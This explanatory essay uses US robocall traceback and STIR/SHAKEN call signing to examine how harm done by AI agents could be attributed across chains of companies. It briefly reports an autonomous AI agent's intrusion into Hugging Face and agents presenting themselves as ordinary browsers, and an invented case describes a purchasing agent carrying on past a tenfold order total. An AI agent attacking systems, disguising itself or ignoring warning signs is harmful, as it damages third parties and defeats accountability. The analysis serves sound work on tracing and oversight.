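# What telephone fraud traceback teaches about attributing harm done by AI agents

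## Harm that reaches its victim through a chain of companies

Telephone traceback finds the source of a phone call by asking each carrier in turn which company handed it the call. It is needed because callers and the people they call often use different phone companies, so a call may cross several networks, and the last carrier usually does not know who placed it. In the United States, traceback is part of a wider effort against illegal automated calls that also includes cryptographically signing caller numbers and removing carriers that let illegal calls in.

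AI agents are systems that use an AI model to plan and take actions through tools on someone's behalf. They now act through chains of companies too. The operator, the person or organisation that deploys an agent and sets its task, often rents the model from one company and connects it to the services of several others. Somebody harmed at the end of the chain may see exactly what happened and still not know whose agent did it. How much the telephone methods could help depends on the details of both the telephone and agent chains.

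The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telecommunications in the US. Congress widened its powers over illegal calls in the *Pallone-Thune Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence Act* (2019), known as the TRACED Act. The Act gave the FCC 18 months, with extensions allowed, to make carriers adopt STIR/SHAKEN, the standards by which a carrier signs the caller number of an internet-based call. It also told the FCC to register a single neutral consortium to run tracebacks. In July 2020 the FCC chose the Industry Traceback Group (ITG), led by the trade association USTelecom. The ITG still held the role when the FCC issued *Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts* (2026). The FCC must report every year on which carriers have refused to take part in tracebacks, and it may take enforcement action against them. It has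 up to four years to penalise intentional robocall violations.

### From caller to recipient

Suppose a fraud ring abroad wants to play a retired teacher in Ohio a recorded warning about her bank account. It opens an account with an internet telephone company and starts dialling a list of numbers. That company is the originating provider, the carrier that starts the call for a customer. It has no direct link to the teacher's phone company, so it passes the call to an intermediate provider, a carrier that neither starts the call nor delivers it. The call eventually reaches the gateway provider, the first US-based carrier to receive it directly from a foreign carrier. In the Federal Register (2022), the FCC described gateway networks as the key entry point for illegal robocalls from abroad. More intermediate providers may carry the call before the terminating provider, the teacher's phone company,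 rings her phone.

Each handover is a hop. Upstream means towards the caller, and downstream means towards the teacher. The Industry Traceback Group (2025) reported in a letter to the FCC that tracebacks averaged 4.9 hops in 2024, down from 5.9 in 2023.

Real paths are more complicated than this one. A call can enter the US, leave and return through another carrier, and the Industry Traceback Group's *Policies and Procedures* (2022) allow for two points of entry in such cases. A call that starts inside the country has no gateway provider, and fraudsters exploit this. USTelecom's *Illegal Robocalls and Call-Based Fraud* describes a shift from foreign internet-based carriers to SIM boxes in the US, which hold many mobile SIM cards and place calls on the major wireless networks. The people behind the calls may still be abroad, but the path now begins at an American mobile carrier.

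No carrier needs to see a call's whole path to do its job. The originating provider knows its customer, or at least the name, means of payment and internet address on the customer's account. The accuracy of these details depends on how carefully the provider checked them. An intermediate provider knows which carrier sent it the call and which one took it next. The terminating provider knows its own subscriber and the carrier that sent it the call.

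The companies in the chain all tend to keep a call detail record, a log entry for each call. Crexendo's *How To Respond to an ITG Traceback Request*, a carrier's instructions to its own staff, lists what they must look up: the calling number, the called number, the date and time, the call's technical identifier if there is one, and the point or upstream provider from which the call came in. The teacher has a little of this information herself. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, asks people who report an illegal call for the number that received it, the number on the display even if they think it is fake, any number they were told to call back, and the exact time. The called number and the time matter most for tracing, because a carrier can use them to find the call in its logs even when the caller's number is false.

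### Why the displayed number can be false

Spoofing, which means showing a caller number other than the one the call comes from, is possible because the telephone network was built on trust between carriers. *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements* (Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig, 2014) describes the older network as a small group of carriers that relied on each other to pass on accurate caller information, with no cryptographic check. That worked while the carriers were few, easy to identify and within reach of legal sanctions. Internet calling removed all of those conditions. Companies that are not traditional carriers, and may not even be in the country whose numbers they use, can now originate calls or pass them along. The same company can be a customer in one call and a carrier in the next.

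Peterson and colleagues separate two uses of a false number. In impersonation, the caller wants to look like somebody in particular, such as the teacher's bank. In anonymisation, the caller does not care whose number appears or whether it is in service, and may switch numbers rapidly to make the calls hard to block or trace.

A ban on all spoofing would prohibit some legitimate calls. A doctor who rings patients from a personal mobile phone has good reason to display the surgery's number, and a call centre working for an airline should show the airline's. STIR/SHAKEN allows these uses because the signing carrier vouches for the customer's right to use a number and does not have to show that the call came from that line.

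### Illegal calls and unwanted ones

The FCC's consumer guide *Stop Unwanted Robocalls and Texts* defines a robocall as a call made with an autodialler or one that carries a prerecorded or artificial voice. Many robocalls are legal. For example, a school may send a recorded closure notice to a home landline without prior consent, and a polling firm may call one with recorded questions. A recorded sales call to a home or mobile number needs the recipient's prior written consent. Recorded or autodialled calls to mobile phones need some form of consent whatever their subject, with a few exceptions such as emergencies. The FCC treats AI-generated voices as artificial voices, so the same consent rules apply to them.

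Whether spoofing is legal depends on the caller's intent. It is illegal to transmit misleading caller information in order to defraud, cause harm or wrongly obtain something of value, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The doctor's spoofing is therefore legal and the fake bank's is not, though both calls display a number other than the caller's own.

A call detail record doesn't show whether the recipient consented to the call or what the caller intended. Two prerecorded sales calls can follow the same path in the same minute, and one can be lawful and the other unlawful because only the first recipient ticked a consent box on a website. A carrier in the middle of the chain can still see call volume and patterns, which may be grounds for suspicion.

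### A purchasing agent's wrong order

In an invented case on the agent side, a bakery owner runs a purchasing agent and tells it to order twelve trays of raspberries for Friday. The bakery is the operator. The agent runtime is the software that holds the instruction, calls the model and carries out the model's output. It runs on the bakery's own computer. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) notes that agents are often split this way, with the model running remotely and the software around it running in the user's workspace.

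The runtime sends the task and a list of available tools to the model vendor, the company that hosts the model. The model returns text and an instruction to use one of those tools. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same sequence, treating the model provider as external to the agent and the tools as independent services. Here the tool is another company's ordering service, which combines the catalogues of many wholesalers. Such connections have become fairly standard. Of the 30 agents that *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common way of linking agents to tools.

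The ordering service buys from a fruit wholesaler on its own trade account and takes delivery at its own depot. A week earlier, the wholesaler had switched from selling raspberries by the tray to selling them in cases of ten, but the ordering service's catalogue still listed them by the tray. The agent asked for twelve trays, the service ordered twelve, and the wholesaler packed twelve cases, or 120 trays. The confirmation showed about ten times the usual total, but the agent carried on. The bakery refuses to pay for the extra 108 trays, and the fruit spoils before the wholesaler can sell it elsewhere.

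No message in this chain was malformed or forged. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) identifies this gap in current shopping protocols, in which a message can be valid in form even though its commercial premise is false or out of date. The wholesaler is the affected service, and each party knows only part of what happened.

| Party | What it sees | What it does not see |
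|---|---|---|
| Operator (bakery) | Its own instruction, the bill, the runtime's log if it keeps one | How the ordering service turned the request into an order |
| Agent runtime | Model replies, tool requests, tool results | The wholesaler's current catalogue |
| Model vendor | Text in and out, time, session and account for each model call | The order itself, except as text the runtime sends back to the model |
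| Tool provider (ordering service) | The request, the bakery's account with it, the order it placed | The owner's original instruction |
| Affected service (wholesaler) | An order from the ordering service, with its account and network address | The bakery, the model vendor, and perhaps that an agent was involved at all |

The model vendor's row follows *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that vendors keep such logs for a limited time. The paper describes the central difficulty as split evidence. The affected party sees the harmful act but not the account behind it, while the vendor has the account but can't efficiently pick out the right session among the many it serves at once. The paper's main real case is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack and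 began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in an evaluation it was running. Nobody connected the attack to its origin until the two investigations met, because nothing standard in the traffic pointed Hugging Face to OpenAI.

Agents could announce themselves, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no documentation that 21 of its 30 agents do so by default. Only 7 publish stable browser identification strings and network address ranges that a website could check, and 6 explicitly present themselves much as an ordinary person's Chrome browser would. When an agent doesn't identify itself, a website has trouble telling a customer's agent from an intruder. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of an agent that opens paywalled articles with a subscriber's valid password. Without identifying data, it looks the same as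 a malicious bot.

Payments leave better evidence than most agent actions. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes protocols in which signed mandates record what the user authorised and tie the payment to a particular checkout. Such a record would help the wholesaler establish that somebody had authorised the purchase. It would not settle the dispute over the berries, because a genuine signature on "twelve units" does not show whether the owner meant trays or cases. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that these mechanisms do not show that the signed cart matched the person's request, and that they work only where the merchant has adopted them.

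The chain can also grow when the seller uses an agent. In the laptop purchase that *Binding Agent ID* (2025) uses as its example, the merchant's agent checks stock and confirms the order. A mistake in that purchase could involve two runtimes and two model vendors.

### Path, source and responsibility

Someone who asks where a harmful call or order "came from" may want to know its path, its source, or who must answer for it by paying, stopping or accepting a penalty. The path is the series of companies and systems it passed through. The source is the party that set it in motion, and attribution means finding that party. Investigations often treat these three questions as one, but each needs different evidence.

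A traceback can identify every company in the chain correctly and still end at the wrong person. Carriers that respond to tracebacks increasingly report that someone broke into their customer's account or phone system and used it to place the calls. The Industry Traceback Group encountered this claim in about 7% of the tracebacks it completed in 2024. Some of those customers may be making excuses, but if the claim is true, the customer is another victim. Tracing an AI agent's actions has the same weakness, because a vendor's log leads to an account, and a thief may have been using it.

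Knowing which agent placed an order does not settle who is responsible for the harm. Suppose the wholesaler asks the ordering service, which names the bakery, and the bakery agrees that its agent placed the order. It is still unclear who should pay for the 108 trays. The owner asked for the right quantity, but the ordering service used an old catalogue, the wholesaler changed its units, and the agent ignored a total that should have stopped it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents* would put much of the burden on the agent, which it says must protect the user from harm and resolve any problems involving third parties, while the user has final responsibility for choosing to use the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes moral responsibility as spread across actors who may be hard to identify, with no single entity in control from end to end. A court could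 easily divide the cost differently depending on which position it followed.

A company's place in the call path also does not decide whether it is held responsible. Suppose two intermediate providers carried the fake bank's call to the teacher. The first had checked the carrier directly upstream and answers the traceback request the same day. The second refuses to respond, so the trace stops and nobody learns who placed the call. The FCC's rules, as summarised in its *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), require a carrier to take reasonable and effective steps to ensure that its direct upstream providers are not using it to carry a high volume of illegal traffic. The first provider took those steps, so it met that duty even though an illegal call got through. The second can face enforcement under the TRACED Act for refusing to respond, even if nobody ever finds the caller.

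## Tracing a phone call back carrier by carrier

To trace the fake bank's call to the teacher, the ITG needs the number called, the number displayed and the exact time of one sample call. The voicemail company YouMail lets customers flag messages from robocallers and sends the ITG the call details and recording, according to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025). Police forces, regulators and carriers on the ITG's steering committee also refer calls. A bank can ask for a trace when fraudsters use its name, though it may have to pay.

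Other samples come from honeypots, which are phone numbers that no customer holds, kept only to catch unwanted calls. The FCC's *Notification of Suspected Illegal Traffic* (2026) relied on ten recorded-voice calls to honeypots run by Verizon and the company ZipDX. Some of the recordings claimed to come from Amazon or the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Because nobody held the numbers, nobody could have consented to the calls, which can't be determined from call detail records.

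Staff at the Industry Traceback Group (ITG) start a trace only if the source is credible, the traffic looks fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and the case justifies the group's limited resources. The grounds for suspicion also matter legally because the ITG relies on a US law that lets carriers share customers' call records to protect themselves or phone users from fraudulent, abusive or unlawful calls. According to the group's *ITG Update*, each request lists these grounds, but they apply to the campaign, a group of calls with the same or nearly the same message. The recipient may still have agreed to the particular call being traced.

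### One carrier at a time

ITG staff enter the call in an online portal, which emails the terminating provider, the teacher's phone company. Someone there searches the company's call detail records for the call to her number at that time, finds the carrier that handed it over and enters that carrier's name in the portal. If the portal has no entry for the carrier, the teacher's phone company must supply contact details. The portal then sends the same request to that carrier, and so on up the chain.

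Since January 2024, each carrier in the US has had 24 hours to answer a traceback request, whether it comes from the ITG, law enforcement or the FCC itself. A 2021 rule had required only a timely response. If five carriers in a chain each took the full 24 hours, the trace would take five days. The ITG's executive director, Joshua Bercu, told Congress in *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu* that traces, which once took months, usually take hours or days.

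The older method was slow because an agency had to serve a separate subpoena on each carrier. The website of the 2026 *U.S.–ASEAN Regional Traceback Workshop* in Jakarta quotes an FCC example in which the new process took under 24 hours to finish an investigation that would have needed at least four subpoenas and two to three months.

The trace ends when a carrier answers that the call came from its own customer. That carrier is the originating provider, and it can identify the account holder and warn them or cut them off. It can also dispute the trace by sending evidence that the call was legal, such as proof of consent. If the Industry Traceback Group (ITG) accepts the evidence, it marks the trace as not counting against the carrier. The group's *Consent Challenges for ITG* notes that such claims rarely hold up.

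When a scam asks the victim to call back, the ITG can trace the callback number instead of the original call. In this process, called a trace forward, the ITG asks the carrier that holds the number who its customer is, and repeats the question if that customer is another phone company. A trace forward can lead to the fraudsters even if the ITG cannot trace the original call, because they need a working line to receive the victim's call.

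Tracing can also help when no crime ring is involved. In 2025 the West Virginia State Police asked the ITG about an anonymous threat to a rural high school. They did not know which carrier to contact. The ITG identified the originating provider and the calling number within hours, and the police learned that the call was not local. According to Bercu, that helped them clear the school and return the students to their families.

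### Who runs the trace and who sees the result

The ITG's members are carriers, the same kind of company it investigates, and those on its executive committee help fund it. Its 2022 policies are meant to limit this conflict of interest. If a trace has recently identified a carrier as the source or US entry point of a suspicious call, the carrier must normally go 60 days without another such finding before it can join. The ITG can also expel a member that keeps appearing in those positions. The FCC must invite rivals to apply for the ITG's role every year, as it did in *Enforcement Bureau Requests Letters of Intent to Become the Registered Industry Consortium* (2026), but none applied in 2024.

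Under the 2022 policies, the carriers in a chain usually learn only where the trace ended. This limits what they learn about each other's business partners, whose identities carriers regard as trade secrets. An organisation that asked for the trace learns who the caller and the originating provider were, and may use that information only to stop the calls.

Rupy (2026) told Congress in *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* that federal and state authorities can look up trace results directly in the portal. Under the policies, they need a subpoena or similar demand to get detailed customer or call records, except in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. The ITG received 330 such demands in 2024, up from 198 the year before. It keeps trace data for at least two years, and Crexendo tells its staff to keep their own records of each request for at least five years.

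Each year the FCC publishes lists of the carriers that took part in tracebacks and those that refused, along with any reasons they gave for refusing. The policies do not provide for telling the teacher her caller's identity.

### A few thousand traces a year

The Industry Traceback Group (2025) gave the FCC the following figures for 2023 and 2024.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
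| Tracebacks of live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 |
| Average hops per traceback | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Carriers identified | 699 | 714 |
| Carriers identified for the first time | 270 | 275 |
| Carriers that failed to answer three or more requests | 94 | 77 |
| Completed traces in which the caller was warned or cut off | 84% | 69% |

Robocall traces fell slightly, but total traces rose by about 15% because the ITG more than doubled its tracing of live scam calls. In a live call, a person speaks to the victim, often posing as a bank's fraud team or a relative. More than 800 of the 5,014 traces in 2024 began with a referral from law enforcement.

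The share fell from 84% in 2023 to 69%, but 2023 may have been the unusual year, since the share in 2022 was nearly 70%, according to the Industry Traceback Group's *ITG 2022 Year in Review* (2023). The percentage also covers only completed traces, so it does not show how often a trace reaches the caller's own carrier, and incomplete traces do not lower it.

Shorter paths do not necessarily mean that tracing got easier. The Industry Traceback Group's *ITG by the Numbers* (2022) gave an average of 4.7 hops for US calls and 5.9 for others, so a shift towards domestic calls would by itself reduce the average. The ITG's later data, which its staff presented to the FCC in early 2026, show such a shift. About half of traces ended abroad in 2020 and fewer than 10% did in 2025, according to *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, a summary by the telecom software company TransNexus.

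That fall may exaggerate how much of the fraud has moved to the US. The ITG relies on carriers to state their own country, and most of the newly identified carriers had described themselves as American. Some fraudsters abroad set up shell companies that look domestic, as Bercu described, or run SIM boxes inside the US. The ITG also identified an average of 30 or more new carriers a month in 2025, or at least 360 over the year, up from 275 in 2024.

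The ITG traced about one in 15 million of the estimated 52.8 billion robocalls in the US in 2024. This ratio somewhat understates its coverage of illegal calls, since many robocalls are legal and don't need tracing. But even if the ITG could trace many more calls, almost every illegal call would remain untraced.

Tracing a small sample of calls can still help stop mass calling, because one campaign may consist of hundreds of thousands or millions of calls, and tracing one can identify the customer behind many of the rest. In 2022, carriers cut off more than 500 callers after tracebacks. The ITG estimated that those callers had been responsible for about 32 million illegal robocalls a day, or roughly 64,000 each. But if a fraud ring divides its calls among several carriers, one trace will reveal only one of its accounts.

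The benefit is much smaller for live scams. A fraudster who uses a stolen account number to call one chosen victim may never make a similar call again, so tracing that call stops little else. Someone also has to notice the scam and report it. The ITG has begun a pilot with several large banks and carriers to find calls that falsely display a bank's number, trace them and look for other potential victims.

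The traced calls are also a poor sample of illegal calling as a whole, because the ITG's choice of calls depends on what honeypots catch, what companies and agencies refer, and which problems it has decided to pursue. For example, it traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes under a special initiative in 2024, and warned that this number does not show what share of scam calls come from SIM boxes. The fall in traces that end abroad may partly reflect similar choices about which calls to trace.

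### Why long chains are fragile

A trace works only if every carrier between the recipient and the originating provider answers, and the originating provider then identifies its customer. Suppose a path has *n* carriers, and each gives a usable answer with probability *p*, regardless of what the others do. The chance of completing the trace is then *pⁿ*. For example, with five carriers and a 90% chance of a usable answer from each, about 59% of traces would succeed. To complete 90% of five-carrier traces, each carrier would have to give a usable answer about 98% of the time.

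The 90% figure is invented. It happens to resemble the ITG's data for 2024, in which 77 of 714 identified carriers, or about 11%, failed to answer three or more requests. But that is a share of carriers, and the calculation uses a share of requests. The two can differ because a large carrier that always answers may receive hundreds of requests, while a small one that ignores them may receive three.

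Real failures probably also cluster near the source. Large phone companies that deliver calls to subscribers have little reason to hide where a call came from, but a small carrier that depends on a robocaller for its income may have a strong one. The early steps of a trace may therefore succeed far more than 90% of the time, and the last one or two far less often. This is a problem because only the last carrier in the trace knows who the customer is.

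### How traces fail

A trace fails most simply when a carrier does not answer promptly, in which case the portal closes the trace and marks the hop as "No Response". The carrier may then face penalties. In November 2026, the FCC effectively cut eight companies off from US phone networks for ignoring repeated requests (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). Punishing a carrier does not recover the missing answer, but it gives other carriers a reason to reply.

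A carrier can also answer without helping. The ITG reported in 2025 that more upstream carriers were claiming they could not find the traced call on their networks. Such a claim may be true, because carriers along the route sometimes change or remove the technical details another company would need to match the call to its own records, and some do so for ordinary reasons such as privacy or compatibility between systems. But a dishonest carrier can make the same claim, so outsiders have difficulty judging it.

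The ITG responded by placing responsibility on the downstream carrier that had named the unhelpful one. This is sensible because the downstream carrier chose to accept the calls, was probably paid for them and ought to know how to reach the company that sent them. It also discourages carriers from doing business with companies that keep poor records. The same approach applies when the named company is an impostor using another carrier's identity.

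Other traces reach the originating provider but still miss the fraudster. This may have happened in the roughly 7% of completed traces in 2024 that involved a claim of hacking. Rupy told Congress that fraudsters appear to be breaking into private branch exchanges, the internal phone systems of businesses. The calls then seem to the carrier to come from an ordinary company that has been a customer for years. Finding the intruder requires evidence that the carriers' call records do not contain, such as login records from the hacked system.

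SIM boxes cause a similar problem at the end of the chain. The trace reaches a mobile carrier, which usually sees what looks like thousands of separate subscribers and no single heavy caller, so cutting off one SIM card does little harm to the operation. But a SIM box generally needs somebody in the US to look after it, and Bercu pointed out that police can arrest that person more easily than a caller abroad.

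### Calls from abroad

The FCC's 24-hour rule covers domestic carriers. The ITG has much less leverage over foreign carriers, though they sometimes answer. It has identified roughly 2,000 carriers from 75 countries in its traces. According to the FCC, robocallers inside and outside the US route calls through foreign internet phone companies, which makes tracing harder for American authorities.

In May 2026, three employees of Blue-Grace Logistics, an American company, received calls on their personal mobile phones from someone posing as its IT department. The caller wanted them to search for internal emails and forward them. Their phones showed Blue-Grace's own toll-free number, but the company that provided the number confirmed that the calls had not come from its network.

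The ITG traced all three calls, which the employees had received within 42 minutes of each other. RGTN USA, a company with a New York address, had brought the calls into the country as the gateway provider. It had received them from TheSwissXperts, a carrier with a Swiss address, which had received them from GUGUcompany. GUGUcompany never replied to the ITG, and the traces ended there without identifying the caller.

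The failed traces were still useful because RGTN and TheSwissXperts appeared together in many other traces. Callers posing as a Texas police department, US Customs, Amazon and Walmart had used the same route. A false emergency call that displayed the number of a New Jersey museum had also taken it, and led to the evacuation of about 500 people from a conference there. The FCC could not name the caller in the Blue-Grace case, but it had enough evidence to order RGTN to investigate the traffic and to block it if RGTN confirmed its own role. RGTN did not have to block calls it found to be legal.

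A foreign carrier would be easier to question if its own country had a tracing system and a regulator that enforced it. The ITG says it is working with companies and authorities in other countries on traceback systems that could combine into a global one. The Jakarta workshop presented the American method to participants from Southeast Asia. A global system would have to settle matters that US rules cover domestically, such as how quickly a carrier must answer and whether privacy law lets it name a customer to an organisation abroad.

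### Automating the search

Labour is one limit on the number of traces. The portal sends its emails automatically, but people at each carrier often have to look up the call and reply. *Jäger* (Adei, Madathil and colleagues, 2024) estimates that tracing a call takes hours of manual work, and describes the ITG as having only a few employees, who completed around 300 traces a month. The paper's system, also called Jäger, would do the search in seconds.

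The easy solutions have serious drawbacks. If every carrier sent its call records to one central database, whoever controlled or broke into it could see who had phoned whom across the country, as well as the carriers' business partners and call volumes. If each carrier instead kept its own records and answered requests automatically, a dishonest carrier could automate false answers.

Jäger uses a central database but encrypts what goes into it. For each call, every participating carrier records the carriers immediately before and after it in the path, and files the record under a label calculated from the call details, *x*. To get the label, the carrier sends *x* in disguised form to a server called the traceback authority, which holds a secret key *k*. The carrier ends up with the label *Fₖ(x)*, and the authority learns nothing about *x*. Carriers that handled the same call can file their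 records under matching labels without contacting each other. An outsider who guesses phone numbers cannot produce the labels without the authority's help.

The carrier locks the record with an unusual kind of encryption in which a digital signature serves as the key. It encrypts the record *m* using the authority's public key *vk* and a piece of text *ℓ* that is linked to the call. The only thing that opens the record is the authority's signature, *σ*, on that same text:

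Enc((*vk*, *ℓ*), *m*) = *c*, and Dec(*σ*, *c*) = *m*.

The company that stores the encrypted record *c* cannot read it. Carriers also sign their uploads with a group signature, which proves that a member of the system sent the record without showing which one. If a record turns out to be false, a designated manager can identify the carrier that signed it.

An investigator who has the teacher's number, the number on her display and the time of the call can use them to obtain the label and find the matching records. After getting the authority's signature, the investigator decrypts the records, which show the path back to the originating provider. Somebody who knows nothing about a call cannot find its records, and the authority can limit how many calls even an approved investigator looks up.

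Jäger can help even when some carriers don't take part, which matters because the carriers closest to fraudsters are probably the least likely to join. If the originating provider uploads its record, the investigator can go straight to that provider. If it doesn't, the next carrier's record may still identify it. Even a record from the middle of the path lets the manual search start closer to the source. Contradictory records can also show that a carrier is acting in bad faith.

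Adei and colleagues built a prototype and found that the computing and data costs per call were low. Total costs rise in proportion to the number of calls, so a small carrier would need few resources. The system uses existing billing records and requires no change to the phone network. However, it only finds the originating provider. Someone still has to decide whether the call was illegal, and the provider still has to identify its customer, so hacked accounts and SIM boxes remain as much of a problem as before.

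The main objection to Jäger is that it does work for every call to trace very few. *Effective and Efficient Automated Spam Call Traceback Schemes* argues that the authority and the central database would become bottlenecks, since every label and every record has to pass through them. Rough arithmetic supports this concern. If each of the 52.8 billion robocalls in 2024 had crossed five carriers, full use of Jäger would have produced about 264 billion records for robocalls alone, and ordinary calls would have added many more. The ITG carried out about 5,000 traces that year. But this comparison understates Jäger's value, because the number of traces is kept low partly by the labour that Jäger would save.

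He and colleagues propose leaving the records with the carriers. In their simpler design, an automated tracing centre connects to each carrier's system and retrieves records only for reported calls. It then follows the path upstream as the ITG does, but without waiting for an employee to reply. The automatic search fails if a carrier refuses access or has old equipment.

Their second design tries to address this weakness. Neighbouring carriers sign and check each other's records in linked blocks, which makes it harder for a carrier to change its account of a call later. A carrier sends a copy of the record to a central server only when a neighbour does not cooperate. In their experiments, both designs handled large volumes efficiently and were about as secure as manual tracing.

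The choice of approach depends largely on which risk one most wants to avoid. Jäger uses encryption to protect call records even from the organisation that stores them, but this requires extra work on every call. The local designs avoid most of that work, but they give a tracing centre a direct connection to carriers' records, so privacy depends more on controlling what the centre retrieves. Manual tracing is slow, which also makes it difficult for anyone to search millions of innocent calls.

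Neither proposal has replaced the existing process. The FCC's account of the Blue-Grace traces in August 2026 still describes the ITG asking each provider to identify the one immediately upstream.

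## What a carrier's signature on a call does and does not prove

STIR/SHAKEN can make the carrier-by-carrier search unnecessary. The originating provider attaches a signed statement that travels with the call. If the fake bank's call reaches the teacher with its signature intact, her phone company can immediately see which carrier signed it.

### How signing works

An internet call begins with a set-up message that contains the calling number and the called number. Before passing this message on, the originating provider's software adds a short token, known as a PASSporT, with five main entries:

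- the caller's number
- the number called
- the time
- an attestation level of A, B or C, which indicates how well the carrier knows its customer and the customer's right to the number
- a reference code, which can help the carrier find the source of the call later

The carrier signs the token *t* with a private key *sk* that only the carrier should hold, producing the signature *σ* = Sign(*sk*, *t*). It also sends the web address of its certificate, which identifies the carrier and contains the matching public key *pk*. The teacher's phone company fetches the certificate and computes Verify(*pk*, *t*, *σ*). The check fails if anyone along the route has changed even one digit of the number.

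Her phone company also checks that the numbers in the token match the call, that the time is recent, that an approved body issued the certificate and that nobody has revoked it. Checking the time and the called number makes it hard for a fraudster to copy a genuine signature onto a different call. If everything matches, somebody with that carrier's key vouched for this number on this call, but the checks don't show whether the carrier was right to vouch for it.

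### Permission to sign

To sign calls in the US, a carrier needs a certificate. It first gets a permit, formally a Service Provider Code token, from the company iconectiv, then takes it to one of 11 approved certification authorities, which issues the certificate. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the conditions for issuing and revoking both. The FCC notice *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes this system and proposes changes to it.

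A carrier needs three things to get a permit: a company number from the National Exchange Carrier Association, a revenue form on file, and an entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database, the FCC register in which a carrier must be listed before other carriers may accept its calls. In comments to the FCC, 49 State Attorneys General (2026) objected that none of these steps involves checking whether the applicant is a legitimate business. When states suing the carrier Avid Telecom sent subpoenas to the addresses its upstream carriers had listed in the database, many came back undeliverable, and some reached people who had never heard of the company.

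*Comments of the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority* (STI-GA, 2026) accepts that bad carriers get into the FCC's database, but argues that the FCC should keep them out. The FCC accepts every filing and removes bad ones later, while STI-GA relies on those filings to decide which carriers may sign calls. A certificate therefore shows that a carrier filed with the FCC, but it is weak evidence that the carrier is honest.

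More than 550 carriers joined the system in 2025, bringing the total to over 1,900, according to STI-GA's annual report. Most of the new carriers joined between June and September, after the FCC had ordered carriers to stop signing calls with other companies' certificates.

Carriers mostly lose their permits for administrative reasons. In 2025, iconectiv revoked 99 permits for unpaid fees and 99 for missing revenue data, though it later reinstated 60 of those carriers. Another seven faced revocation after the FCC deleted their database entries.

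Removal for dishonest signing is much rarer. The FCC said STI-GA had never permanently revoked a permit on its own initiative except over fees or missing data. STI-GA disputes this. It says state attorneys general brought eight investigations to it, and it permanently revoked the carrier's permit in one of them. It suspended a second carrier, which permanently lost its permit after the FCC acted, and the other six corrected their signing. Even by STI-GA's account, a carrier that signs falsely has had little reason to expect to lose its permit.

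### What A, B and C mean

| Level | What the signing carrier asserts |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It is responsible for putting the call onto the internet-based phone network, has a direct, authenticated relationship with its customer and can identify them, and has verified the customer's association with the number |
| B (partial) | The same, except that it has not verified the customer's association with the number |
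| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, as when a gateway provider passes on a foreign call, or it cannot meet the conditions for A or B |

An A therefore means that the carrier claims to know who its customer is and that the customer has the right to use the number. It does not cover what the customer plans to say or whether the recipient agreed to hear it. If the fraud ring sets up a company, opens an account in its name and rents a number from the same carrier, that carrier may be able to sign the calls to the teacher with an accurate A. Consumer groups including the National Consumer Law Center made this point to the FCC in NCLC (2026), warning that callers can rent numbers for temporary use.

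A lower level is not evidence of fraud either. Suppose the airline's call centre gets its numbers from one carrier and places its calls through another. The second carrier knows the call centre but did not assign the numbers, so without further evidence it should sign with a B. Similarly, when a call comes through a reseller, the carrier that signs it may know only that reseller, which may have sold the service to another reseller.

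The technical standard lets each carrier decide what evidence is enough to show that a customer has the right to use a number, and relies on the carrier's concern for its reputation to keep it careful. That is a weak incentive for a carrier paid by the volume of calls it handles.

### The imitation of President Biden in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. It urged them to save their vote for November. Their phones displayed a number linked to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

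The ITG traced the calls to Lingo Telecom, the originating provider, which identified its customer as Life Corporation, a Texas company. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, later admitted commissioning the calls and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. He had paid a magician to make the recording.

Lingo had signed 3,978 of the calls with an A. According to the FCC, it did so only because its customer had certified that it was associated with the numbers it used. Lingo had not verified this for the number on the voters' screens, so its A was false. The signatures were still cryptographically valid and correctly identified Lingo, which made them useful for finding the source of the calls.

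Lingo agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million and to give an A only when it had provided the number to the caller itself. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million the following month. New Hampshire also prosecuted him for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. He argued that the primary had been a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it. Kramer admitted he was behind the calls, and the dispute at trial was over whether they were a crime, which a better signature or a faster trace would not have settled.

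### Signatures that never arrive

STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks. If a call crosses an older segment, it normally loses its signature before it reaches the teacher's phone company.

TransNexus publishes monthly figures from hundreds of carriers that use its software. In September 2025, 38.0% of calls arrived with a signature, the lowest share in 18 months (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025*, 2025). The share rose to 44.5% by February 2026 (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026*, 2026) and to 54.8% in August, the highest the company had recorded (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026).

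Whether a call arrives signed depends heavily on which carriers handle it. The call analytics company TNS found that 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. A missing signature may therefore have more to do with the age of the equipment along the route than with the caller. Missing signatures also put small carriers at a disadvantage, because their customers' calls are more likely to arrive unsigned.

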